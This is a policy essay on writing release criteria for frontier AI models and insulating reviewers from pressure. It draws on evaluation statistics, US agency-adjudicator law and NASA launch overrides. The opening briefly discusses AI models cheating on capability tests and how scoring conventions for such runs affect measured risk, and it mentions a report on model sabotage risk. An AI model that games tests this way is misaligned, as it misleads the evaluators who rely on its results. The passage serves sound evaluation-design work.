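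Each convention is defensible. A model that cheated did not do the work, so an employer would count the run as a failure. Discarding such runs avoids having to score them, but the remaining tasks may not be typical. If a safety ceiling counts cheating as failure, however, a model that cheats more will have a shorter measured horizon and appear safer. A drafter worried about dangerous capability would probably choose one of the other two conventions. But METR called none of the three figures robust, so a sensible criterion would also specify what happens when the testers won't vouch for their own figure.

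A threshold with an exact figure can still require a lot of judgement. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies, among other cases, if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI, which it defines as two years of normal progress in one. If normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year. But somebody has to estimate the normal rate, and it must also be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the change.

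The words "or expect" turned out to matter in a November prospectus filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic determined in the filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. A reviewer with only that threshold to apply would need to know whether a company-wide finding counts against the model under review.

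### What ten test runs can settle

Even with an agreed scoring rule, a small test may not show whether a model meets a release criterion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step cyberattack. One version finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10. If a criterion blocked any model that would finish at least half the time over many runs, ten runs might be too few to tell whether either version should be blocked.

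An exact 95% interval contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result, assuming that the runs are independent. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate at the lower end would succeed three or more times only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate at the upper end would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. Both intervals contain 50%, so a reviewer cannot tell from either result whether the model is above or below the threshold.

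Ten runs can exclude a true rate of 50% at this level of confidence only if the model finishes at most once or at least nine times. If it kept finishing 30% of the time, 30 runs would be just enough to show that its true rate is below 50%. If it kept finishing 60% of the time, which is much closer to the threshold, it would take about 110 runs to show that its true rate is above 50%.

A drafter could ignore the interval and block any model that finishes five or more of ten runs. This rule is clear, but it would often give the wrong result. A model with a true completion rate of 60% would pass about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would fail about 37% of the time. If the developer could repeat the test and submit its best result, the 60% model would have a better than even chance of passing within four attempts.

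More runs reduce only the errors that come from chance. They can't show whether the simulation resembles the networks that real attackers would face.

### Drafting the criteria

The drafter starts by naming the test and the scoring rule, because later choices depend on them. This means specifying the version of the test, the number of runs, the tools the model may use, and how to treat cheating and crashed runs. Every run should count, so that nobody can pick the best batch. The criterion should also identify the exact version of the model, since developers keep training between tests. Under its framework, Google checks later versions for new capabilities or material gains in performance, and reassesses a version if the gain could undermine the case for accepting its risks.

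The drafter then decides who bears the burden of proof. On the same evidence, both versions of Mythos Preview pass if the reviewer must show that they are above the 50% line, and both fail if the developer must show that they are below it.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people collect. A developer who benefits from doubt has little reason to pay for more runs. If doubt counts against the developer, a model with a true completion rate of 30% would pass a ten-run test only about 15% of the time, but a hundred-run test about 98% of the time. In the longer test, it could complete the task up to 39 times and still be clearly below half. Putting the burden on the developer therefore seems right for severe risks, provided the criterion states how much evidence is enough. Otherwise, an executive who wants to block a product can keep asking for more tests.

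OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it designated the model Critical on 1 September. It is unclear whether a criterion that applies when a model "reaches" a threshold would cover the 25 days in between, but one that applies when testers cannot rule the threshold out would. Anthropic partly treated doubt about Claude Opus 4.6 as a reason for caution. It determined in February 2026 that the model did not cross its threshold for AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

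Next, the drafter specifies which version of the criteria governs a pending release. The natural choice is the version in force when the developer submits the model, with an exception for criteria that need to be tightened urgently. Outsiders also need notice of changes, but they may first read a criterion on the day it starts to apply, because Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

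Google sets alert thresholds below the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level. If it finds the model distant and the risk acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the threshold is too sensitive, but a company could also loosen a threshold because it is in a hurry to release. A loosened alert threshold should therefore also apply only to later models.

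Waivers come after that, because a waiver means little until everyone knows which text it sets aside. Google's exception for security that it finds "adequate" works as a waiver without an expiry date. Anthropic's policy has a better mechanism. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. A drafter could go further and require that each waiver cover only one criterion and one model, include written reasons and an end date, and be granted by someone other than the person who asked for it. Repeated waivers of the same criterion would then be a reason to revise it.

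The last step is to set a date for that revision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 company policies that provide for updates, but only eight that set conditions for halting development. An update provision does little for a reviewer if the company can revise its policy at any time. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. The versions on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page appeared seven to nine months apart.

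A short criterion built this way might read:

> A model passes if it finishes version 2 of the named simulation in at most 39 of 100 runs. Cheating counts as finishing. The testers report every run, and if they cannot vouch for the result, the model fails until they can. These terms apply to every model a developer submits before 1 July. Looser terms apply only to later models.

### Whether fixed criteria go stale too quickly

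One objection to criteria written in advance is that AI changes too fast for them. Running a simulation a hundred times may be informative in January and useless by June, because every new model completes it or attackers have moved to other methods. Anthropic gave similar reasons when it stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests kept changing.

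Anthropic's later record supports the objection. It issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold does not apply if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors offset the gain, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A reviewer bound to the February wording would have been applying a text that Anthropic no longer thought expressed what it meant.

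Scheduled revision differs from revision during a case. When the date is fixed in advance, the drafters can collect evidence from several releases, publish a proposal and hear objections. During a case, they already know the result and can work out which change would reverse it. Anthropic's July amendment may well have been right on the merits, but readers can judge an amendment more easily when no model's release depends on it. Frequent revision also makes results hard to compare over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons that had been updated since the previous report. Applying both the old and new criteria to the first model after a revision would show how much of any change in the result came from the revised criteria.

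The reply is weaker for a company that always has another model in preparation, because on any revision date its staff will probably know which model is coming and roughly how it scores. A schedule therefore helps only if looser criteria don't apply to pending models, and "pending" should include models that the company has begun to test.

A schedule also can't deal with a danger that nobody foresaw, so the reviewer needs a backup standard that lets it refuse a release, with written reasons, because of a serious risk that the criteria don't cover. The refusal could lapse after 30 days unless someone writes the missing criterion, so that an executive can't use it to block a product indefinitely. If a test stops working between revisions, the developer and the reviewer could agree on a replacement before either sees the results.

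This still leaves some safe models waiting because of an outdated number. With revisions every six months, such a model could wait almost half a year, which is a long time for a company whose rivals release models every few months. This delay is the strongest argument for allowing any waivers.

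## Protecting the people who apply the criteria

A clear criterion is of little use if nobody dares to report that a product has failed it, and the person who must report the failure usually depends on a superior for pay and promotion. US federal agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, because they employ thousands of adjudicators to decide cases in which the agency may prefer a certain result. Congress gave some of these adjudicators strong protection and others much less. Superiors have put pressure on both groups, and courts and researchers have tried to work out whether the pressure changed any decisions.

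### Protections in the statutes

Administrative law judges have the strongest protection. Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges’ Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* reports that the executive branch has more than 1,000 of them and about 10,000 other adjudicators. But the Administrative Procedure Act's separation of functions does not apply to agency heads, so a commissioner may vote to charge a company and, a year later, vote on whether the judge was right to clear it.

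Private conversations are hard to police because they leave no trace in the file. The Act already limited whom a judge may consult. In 1976 Congress also barred anyone outside the agency with an interest in a formal case from discussing its merits privately with the judge, the agency's heads or the staff who help them decide. An official who receives such a message must put it in the public record, and the agency may penalise the party that sent it, in serious cases by ruling against that party.

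In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court applied this rule to the president and his staff. Environmental groups claimed that the White House had privately pressed committee members who were deciding whether to exempt timber sales in Oregon from the Endangered Species Act. Most members were senior officials the president had appointed, and the government argued that he could not be an outsider to his own executive branch. The court held that he was an outsider for this purpose, because Congress had told the committee to decide on a public record after a hearing. It is uncertain whether the ruling would survive the Supreme Court's more recent view of presidential power.

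Agencies also can't reward or punish administrative law judges in the ordinary ways. A statute fixes their pay scale, and the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, decides where each post falls on it. The employing agency may not rate a judge's performance or award a bonus. The agency must assign cases in rotation as far as practicable, which makes it harder to send a sensitive case to a friendly judge.

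Agencies used to choose new judges from candidates the personnel office had ranked by examination. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's judges were officers whom the Commission itself had to appoint, and President Trump then ended the examination for all agencies. Agency heads now have much more say over who becomes a judge, but the rules on pay and removal still limit what they can do to judges once appointed.

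Immigration judges and patent judges have fewer protections, although their decisions matter just as much to the people who appear before them:

| Adjudicator | Who appoints | Statutory ground for removal | Who can set aside a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative law judge | The agency's head | Good cause, which the Merit Systems Protection Board must find after a hearing | The agency, on appeal or on its own motion |
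| Immigration judge | The Attorney General | Cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service", the usual test for career employees | The Board of Immigration Appeals and the Attorney General |
| Administrative patent judge | The Secretary of Commerce | The same test for career employees | The Director of the Patent and Trademark Office, since 2021 |

All three depend on their agencies for clerks, offices and working time, which no removal rule protects.

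### What *Slaughter* decided about people who judge

The Supreme Court has put removal protection in doubt. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He alleged none of these, and told the commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices held that he could dismiss commissioners without those grounds. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that officers who use it are using the president's power. He thought voters could hold a president responsible for those officers only if the president could dismiss them at will.

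The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected members of the same commission for 90 years. In *Humphrey's*, the Court had classified much of the Commission's work as "quasi-judicial" or "quasi-legislative" and concluded that the Commission exercised no executive power. Roberts rejected these categories. He pointed out that the Commission writes binding rules, sues in federal court and decides cases in-house, and he called each of these powers executive. The Commission can order a company to do something, under threat of financial penalties, before any court has seen the case.

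All that remains of *Humphrey's* is the rule that the president need not be able to dismiss the members of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power." Roberts's example was bodies that help Congress by investigating and reporting. Dozens of commissions with protections like the Trade Commission's, including the one that licenses nuclear reactors, do much more than investigate and report.

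Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, answered that other safeguards mean little without removal protection. Congress can require a commission to include members of both parties and give them long terms, but a president can dismiss all the members from the other party at once. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, worried that Congress had given these agencies power to make law and judge disputes when it believed that presidents couldn't control them. He wrote that the agencies can still judge disputes in-house, but now under the White House's control.

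#### Officials who only adjudicate

The opinion offers support both for and against protecting officials who only decide cases from dismissal. If in-house adjudication is executive power, the president should be able to dismiss anyone who performs it. But the majority declined to decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims. It also said in a footnote that Congress may stop the president from dismissing local judges in the District of Columbia, because they exercise the District's judicial power rather than the president's power.

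*Wiener v. United States* (1958) is the closest precedent for a purely adjudicatory body. President Eisenhower had dismissed a member of a commission that decided compensation claims from people imprisoned or interned in the Second World War. The Court, relying on *Humphrey's*, held that he lacked the power to do so. In *Slaughter*, the majority distinguished *Wiener* because the commission only adjudicated, and only a narrow class of claims. It also noted that *Wiener*'s constitutional analysis was one paragraph long. Sotomayor doubted that anyone could rely on *Wiener* now that *Humphrey's* no longer supported it. She asked why the Tax Court might be exempt if all adjudication inside the executive branch is executive. She also asked how the Court would treat a body that mostly adjudicates but has some other duties.

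The National Labor Relations Board is one such body. According to the National Law Review's *What the Supreme Court’s Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* (2026), a former member could argue that the Board resembles the courts on which the majority reserved judgment, because it mainly decides complaints about unfair labour practices. She would probably lose, according to the article, because the Board also enforces the law against private parties.

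#### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, on the president's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged mortgage fraud before she took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court voted five to four to uphold the governors' protection from removal without cause, for historical reasons. Early Congresses had created the First and Second Banks of the United States, which kept monetary policy away from the president, and the majority thought the Federal Reserve continued that tradition. Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. If the Court looks for founding-era counterparts in later cases, as the Service suggests it might, few modern regulators will have one.

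*Cook* also shows what an effective protection against removal includes. The president needs a substantial reason, judged by how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. He must tell the governor the charges and let her answer them, though perhaps only in writing. A court can review the reason and order that she stay in office while the case continues. Without such an order, a reviewer who was unlawfully dismissed might win back pay three years later, but a replacement would have decided the pending cases by then.

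#### Administrative law judges

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court didn't decide whether administrative law judges can keep their protection from removal. They are probably inferior officers, meaning officers who work under a presidential appointee. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court allowed Congress to restrict the removal of inferior officers appointed by department heads, and *Slaughter* did not overrule that case. But the *Slaughter* majority wrote approvingly of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers up to the president, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists administrative law judges among the officials the reasoning may affect. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

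Lower courts had already disagreed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit upheld the Labor Department's administrative law judges' protection from removal. The next year the Fifth Circuit struck down that protection for the Securities and Exchange Commission's judges. The Supreme Court affirmed the Fifth Circuit's judgment in 2024 on a different ground. In February 2025, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer defend the judges' protection in court.

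The protection also depends on the Merit Systems Protection Board, which has to approve each judge's dismissal. President Trump removed one of the Board's members in 2025, and the Supreme Court let the removal stand while she sued, saying the government would probably show that the Board exercises considerable executive power. A judge's job may therefore depend on a ruling by Board members whom the president can dismiss without cause.

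Procedural protections are more legally secure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules for how agencies work, such as the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress could still require an open record, forbid private contacts and keep prosecutors out of the judge's deliberations. These rules are worth having, but they guard only against influence that requires communication. A judge who has seen a colleague lose her job may do what a superior wants without being told.

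A federal review body that only investigates and reports may still be able to have members who are protected from dismissal. If its refusals bind private companies, however, it uses a power that the Court treats as executive, so the president can probably dismiss its members. *Slaughter* doesn't stop a company's board of directors from giving its own safety reviewers secure contracts, though.

### Disability judges with high grant rates

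In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration put pressure on its administrative law judges, who were among the best-protected adjudicators in government. The agency pays benefits to people who are too disabled to work. A state office makes the first decision, and a claimant who loses can ask for a hearing before one of these judges. The judges reversed more than half of the refusals they heard, but the rate varied widely from judge to judge. In 1980 Congress told the agency to review their decisions.

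The agency identified the judges who granted benefits most often and had its Appeals Council, which can reverse a judge, review their awards before claimants received any money. Managers offered counselling to judges whose awards the Council often reversed and indicated that other steps might follow if they did not improve. The agency had a reasonable case for checking awards in particular, because claimants appeal refusals but never awards, so it has to look for mistaken awards itself. But singling out the judges who granted benefits most often also gave every judge reason to expect trouble for granting too many claims.

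The judges' association sued, and in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), Judge Joyce Hens Green found that the agency had been preoccupied with grant rates and that judges could reasonably feel pressure to award benefits less often. She thought the programme violated the spirit of the Administrative Procedure Act, even if it broke no specific provision. She found no evidence that any judge had consciously given in, but considered it common sense that the pressure might have affected close cases. She refused an injunction because the agency had already stopped selecting judges by their grant rates.

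In *Nash v. Bowen* (1989), a judge from Buffalo challenged several other forms of management, and an appeals court ruled against him. It accepted reviews by fellow judges and monthly production goals as reasonable ways to run a large system. The court said that forcing judges to reverse a smaller share of refusals would clearly infringe their independence, but it upheld the trial court's finding that the agency had not done so. It also held that judges must follow the agency head on policy and the meaning of the law.

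Together, the two rulings allow a superior to tell adjudicators what the rule is, check their work for errors and expect them to finish a reasonable number of cases, but not to ask for fewer approvals. This distinction is workable but hard to enforce, because a manager can ask for accuracy while everybody knows which mistakes the manager minds. If the agency had drawn a random sample of every judge's decisions and checked refusals as carefully as awards, it would have found errors in both directions without signalling which result it preferred.

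The agency also produced unusually good evidence about the effect of rules. For a 1982 report to Congress, it had two other groups reconsider about 3,600 cases that its judges had already decided. The judges had granted benefits in 64%. The Appeals Council, which used the same standards as the judges, would have granted them in 48%. The third group, which used the standards of the state offices, would have granted them in 13%. Some of the difference between the judges and the other groups must have come from the hearings, since only the judges had met the claimants. But the other two groups both worked from the files, and the 35-point difference between them suggests how much a change of standard can affect decisions without any pressure on the people making them.

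### Immigration judges and the administration in office

Immigration judges decide whether the government may deport someone and whether that person should receive asylum. They are Justice Department lawyers who act as the Attorney General's delegates, although the department's regulations require them to use independent judgement.

An Attorney General can lawfully change immigration judges' decisions by changing the rule they apply. To do this, the Attorney General takes over a single case and decides it in an opinion that binds every judge. In 2018 Jeff Sessions used this power in *Matter of A-B-* to narrow asylum for victims of domestic violence. Merrick Garland withdrew the opinion in 2021, and Pam Bondi restored it in September 2025. After each change, a conscientious judge might have reached a different result for the same claimant on the same evidence. Other measures affect the judges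 themselves. From 2018 the Justice Department expected each judge to complete 700 cases a year, a target that the next administration dropped.

In *An Empirical Study of Political Control over Immigration Adjudication*, Kim and Semet (2020) looked for the overall effect of politics on more than 830,000 removal proceedings that judges decided between January 2001 and June 2019, after hearings on the merits. They used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to control for more than a dozen variables that might affect a decision. The administration in office at the time still predicted whether the judge would order removal.

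With so many cases, chance is not a plausible explanation. But an administration issues new precedents, arrests different people, hires different judges and sets different targets all at once, and some of these changes are hard to control for. The study is good evidence that immigration courts do not decide independently of the administration in power, but much weaker evidence that judges gave in to pressure.

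#### The dismissals since 2025

The second Trump administration went further and began dismissing judges. On 14 February 2025, the office that runs the immigration courts told Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, two assistant chief immigration judges who were permanent employees, that their employment would end that day. An administrative judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the Justice Department to take them back because it had skipped the procedures the civil service statute requires.

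The two members of the Merit Systems Protection Board reversed this in March 2026. *Jackler and Jaroch Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026) holds that immigration judges are inferior officers with significant adjudicative and policymaking authority, and that the Attorney General can therefore dismiss them at will under the Constitution. It also holds that the Board has no jurisdiction over their appeals, although both sides had accepted that it did. The Board noted that the judges take evidence, issue subpoenas, use their own judgement and make decisions that become final if nobody appeals. A designer would want a release reviewer to have much the same powers, but the Board relied partly on them to conclude that a superior could dismiss the judge without giving a reason.

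The Merit Systems Protection Board discussed the decision again in the appeals of 11 more dismissed immigration judges. Government Executive (2026) reported that the Justice Department had used the same constitutional argument to dismiss hundreds of employees, including prosecutors who had worked on cases about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Board, agreed in June that all its members would hear the two judges' case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). The National Association of Immigration Judges (2026) filed a brief asking for a reversal.

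Ricketts (2026), writing in *Quick Take* for a group that opposes the dismissals, expected the court to hear argument before the end of the year. She considers *Jackler* perhaps the best case for persuading the Supreme Court to protect career employees, and fears that *Rogoff v. Trump*, a less suitable case, will reach the Court first. *Jackler* may be stronger for tactical as well as legal reasons, since people who doubt that civil servants in general need protection may still feel uneasy about dismissing judges.

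A dismissed judge has few other remedies. She can claim discrimination, but in one such suit the Justice Department argued that it could remove the judge at any time (Lotshaw, 2026, *DOJ Argues Immigration Judges Can Be Fired Without Cause*). Two weeks later a judge's bias suit survived an attempt to dismiss it (Foretek, 2026, *Fired Immigration Judge's Bias Suit Can Proceed*), and another former judge sued, claiming that the department had dismissed her for taking a photograph with the folk singer Joan Baez.

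Immigration judges who want to complain publicly while in office face a policy that restricts their speeches, which began in Trump's first term and continued under President Biden. In May 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a ruling that had let the judges' challenge go forward in an ordinary court. According to AP's *Supreme Court sides with Trump in dispute over immigration judges speech restrictions* (2026), the case raised doubts about whether the complaint system for federal employees still works after the president dismissed some of the officials who run it. Varona's *Immigration Judges Warn Justices Of 1st Amend. 'Black Hole'* (2026) reported that by November the judges' organisation was asking the Supreme Court for direct access to the courts.

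#### What happened to asylum decisions

Asylum grants fell over the same period. TRAC, a research group that collects immigration court records, found that judges granted asylum in about 38% of the cases they decided in August 2024 and about 19% in August 2025. By the end of 2025, the courts had also lost more than 100 of their roughly 700 judges to dismissals, resignations and retirements.

Some judges may have become afraid, but other changes could also help explain the difference between the two figures. In April 2025, the office that runs the courts had told judges that they could reject legally deficient asylum applications without a full hearing. The mix of applicants had probably changed too, as the government detained more people and moved their cases ahead. Bondi's restoration of *Matter of A-B-* does not explain the difference, because it came a few weeks after the second figure.

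The average grant rate would also fall if the judges who left had granted asylum more often than their colleagues, even if everybody who stayed decided as before. A researcher could remove this effect by following only the judges who served in both years. If their grant rates for similar claims fell sharply after the dismissals began, fear would be a more plausible explanation, although the April guidance could also explain the drop.

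### Patent judges and the power to choose cases

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board lets a company challenge a patent the government has already granted, usually because a competitor is suing the company over it, and the board's judges can cancel the patent. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), a medical device maker that had lost its patent claims argued that these judges had too much power for officials appointed by a cabinet secretary. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, holding that an inferior officer can't make a final decision for the executive branch unless a superior can review it.

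An appeals court had already found the same defect and cured it by removing the judges' protection from dismissal, so that a superior could control them through fear of losing their jobs. The Supreme Court kept that protection and instead gave the Director of the Patent and Trademark Office power to review the judges' decisions and replace them with the Director's own.

The government had argued that this was unnecessary because the Director could already influence results by choosing which judges heard a case. Roberts considered that worse, since the losing party would get neither an impartial decision from experts nor an open decision from an official who took responsibility for it. His objection applies equally to a chief executive who quietly changes a release committee's membership instead of overruling it.

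Open review left some indirect methods of control in place. The patent statute lets the Director decide whether the Board will hear a challenge, and nobody can appeal that choice. Earlier Directors had left that decision to the judges, who agreed to hear about two-thirds of the petitions in the 2024 fiscal year. In March 2025, the acting Director began deciding personally whether to turn petitions away on discretionary grounds, such as the likelihood that a court would rule first. In October, John Squires, the new Director, took over the whole decision and consulted the judges only as advisers. The share of petitions that went ahead fell sharply over 2025.

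Squires argued that judges who select their own cases may appear to be keeping themselves busy, and the statute does give the choice to the Director. The judges received fewer cases, but he didn't have to influence their view of any patent, so a study of their rulings might find no change. Researchers who want to know whether an adjudicator still checks anything therefore have to count the cases that never reach it. This is why the first of the five questions is whether a decision must come before the reviewer.

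### Testing for influence

Suppose an agency's adjudicators approved 40% of 1,000 applications before a new minister took office and 30% of 1,000 comparable applications afterwards. Some difference would appear by chance even if nothing had changed. The standard error measures how large a chance difference usually is. For two approval rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, from samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent cases, the standard error of the gap is

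√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

The standard error of the gap here is √(0.4 × 0.6/1,000 + 0.3 × 0.7/1,000), or about 2.1 percentage points. The observed gap of 10 points is about 4.7 standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors, in either direction, only about 5% of the time, and one of more than four almost never, so this gap reflects a real change.

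The calculation doesn't show why approvals fell, and a lawful new rule might account for the whole drop. One check is to look at cases the rule doesn't affect. If the minister narrowed the criteria for new applicants but left renewals alone, approvals of renewals should stay at about 40%. If they also fell to 30%, the new rule doesn't fully explain the drop. Another check is to give old files to adjudicators who don't know the original results and have them apply the old rule, much as Social Security had other groups decide its judges' cases.

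The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful when a few people decide many of them. Suppose 20 adjudicators decided the first 1,000 cases and 20 others decided the second 1,000, with 50 cases each. If an adjudicator's approval rate typically differs from the average by 20 points, the largest source of variation is which adjudicators happened to be sitting, and the same 10-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors. Adjudicators in asylum cases can realistically differ this much. Following the same adjudicators through both periods removes most of the problem.

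Researchers who study adjudicators singled out by a superior for high approval rates can also mistake a chance decline for an effect of the review. An adjudicator whose long-run approval rate is 60% will approve at least 70% of a batch of 50 cases about one time in ten. If the agency picks that person for special review after such a batch, the next one will probably contain fewer approvals with or without the review. The researchers need a comparison group of adjudicators who had equally high rates but whom the agency did not review.

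With ten cases in each set, a fall from 40% to 30% means the adjudicators approved four cases before and three afterwards. The standard error is now about 21 points, more than twice the size of the fall. If the true approval rate had stayed at 35% throughout, two sets of ten would differ by at least one approval about 81% of the time. Even a fall from four approvals to none would be weak evidence, because four approvals scattered at random over the 20 cases would all land in the same set about 9% of the time. A researcher would need roughly 360 cases in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 40% to 30%.

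Researchers studying AI releases have far fewer than 360 comparable cases. A leading developer releases a few major models a year and revises its criteria between them, so even ten comparable cases would be a generous estimate. An unbroken run of approvals might mean that the models were safe, that the reviewers gave in to pressure, or that the company withdrew the doubtful models before review.

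Paired reviews provide more information from a small number of models. A company could give each file to its own committee and, separately, to an outsider whose job does not depend on the release. Suppose they disagreed on six of ten models and the committee was more lenient every time. If each reviewer were equally likely to be the more lenient one in any disagreement, the same reviewer would be more lenient in all six only about 3% of the time. This would show a consistent difference between the reviewers but not its cause, since the committee might just be more tolerant of risk.

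An investigator would have to look at individual cases to find the cause. If the committee drafted a "fail" decision on Tuesday, the chief executive met its chair on Wednesday, and the committee issued a "pass" on Thursday with no new test results, that sequence would be better evidence of pressure than any approval rate. The investigator can see it only if the company keeps the drafts and records who met whom.

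## Handling overrides in spaceflight, aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Quiet pressure on a reviewer is hard to prove, but an open override leaves a record because somebody has to sign it. At NASA, the US aircraft and drug regulators, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, specialists have reached one conclusion about a technology when a superior wanted another. Some superiors explained themselves in writing, while others got what they wanted without formally overruling anyone.

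### Spaceflight

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles for years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. One office, the Space Shuttle Program, controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers from those requirements. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), 3,233 waivers covered parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of them had gone ten years without a review.

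While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to argue that there was a danger without the images that might have shown it. The Board thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof, and that managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe. Safety staff attended the meetings but said little, and they depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding.

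After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, a presidential commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office without giving its head that authority, and safety staff still relied on other programmes for money. Reviews in 1990, 1999 and 2002 each found that they lacked independence. The Board therefore proposed an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would write the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

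The Board didn't think more careful managers would be enough. Anyone responsible for a launch date has to weigh it against safety, and an adviser who depends on that person will feel some of the same pressure. The Board used two US Navy programmes as models. SUBSAFE certifies submarines against flooding, and its programme managers can depart from a requirement only with approval from both the organisation that owns the requirement and the one that verifies compliance. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years. The Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident.

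The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force launches. About 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones. This suggests that independent verification helps, but the Air Force may also have used more mature rockets or spent more on each launch, which could explain part of the difference.

#### What NASA did with the proposal

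NASA made its chief engineer, Rex Geveden, the independent authority. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that he had delegated his power to 44 experts, each with a written warrant for a particular system or discipline. They also took over the shuttle's many waivers. Wayne Hale, the shuttle's deputy manager, said in *Independent Safety Group Tackles Launch Waivers for Discovery's Flight* that he didn't know whether the team could examine every waiver before launch day.

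The warrants didn't last long. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, moved the authority into the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. Those engineers still didn't report to programme managers, who still couldn't change safety requirements. But the engineering and programme chains of command both led to Griffin, so he answered for the schedule and also settled disputes about safety.

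Griffin soon had to settle one. Harwood (2006), in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, reported that NASA's safety director, Bryan O'Connor, and its new chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted "no-go" on a July launch of the shuttle *Discovery* because they were worried about foam on some of the fuel tank's brackets. NASA had rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning that unless engineers redesigned the foam, it would probably cause a catastrophic strike at some point in the life of the programme. Both men crossed out the words of concurrence on the flight's approval certificate and wrote their objections by hand. They added that they wouldn't appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the space station until a rescue flight arrived.

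Griffin doubted the rating and saw no direct threat to the crew. He also wanted to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010. In the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Chief Betting on Safe Shuttle Liftoff*, he defended keeping to that schedule as "what you pay us for as taxpayers." Spaceflight Now reported that most of those at the review agreed with him. But the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* called it "unprecedented" to launch after such a finding by the safety office and the chief engineer.

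The dispute combined two disagreements. The first was about how likely the foam was to destroy a shuttle. Griffin was an engineer himself, but he was no better placed to judge this than his specialists. The second was about whether finishing the station was worth risking a vehicle, which was his decision to make. The Board had wanted reviewers who never had to consider the schedule, so someone else had to weigh it.

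*Discovery* returned safely, but that is weak evidence about who was right. A safe return had a probability of 99% if the chance of losing the shuttle was 1 in 100, and still 90% if the chance was 1 in 10.

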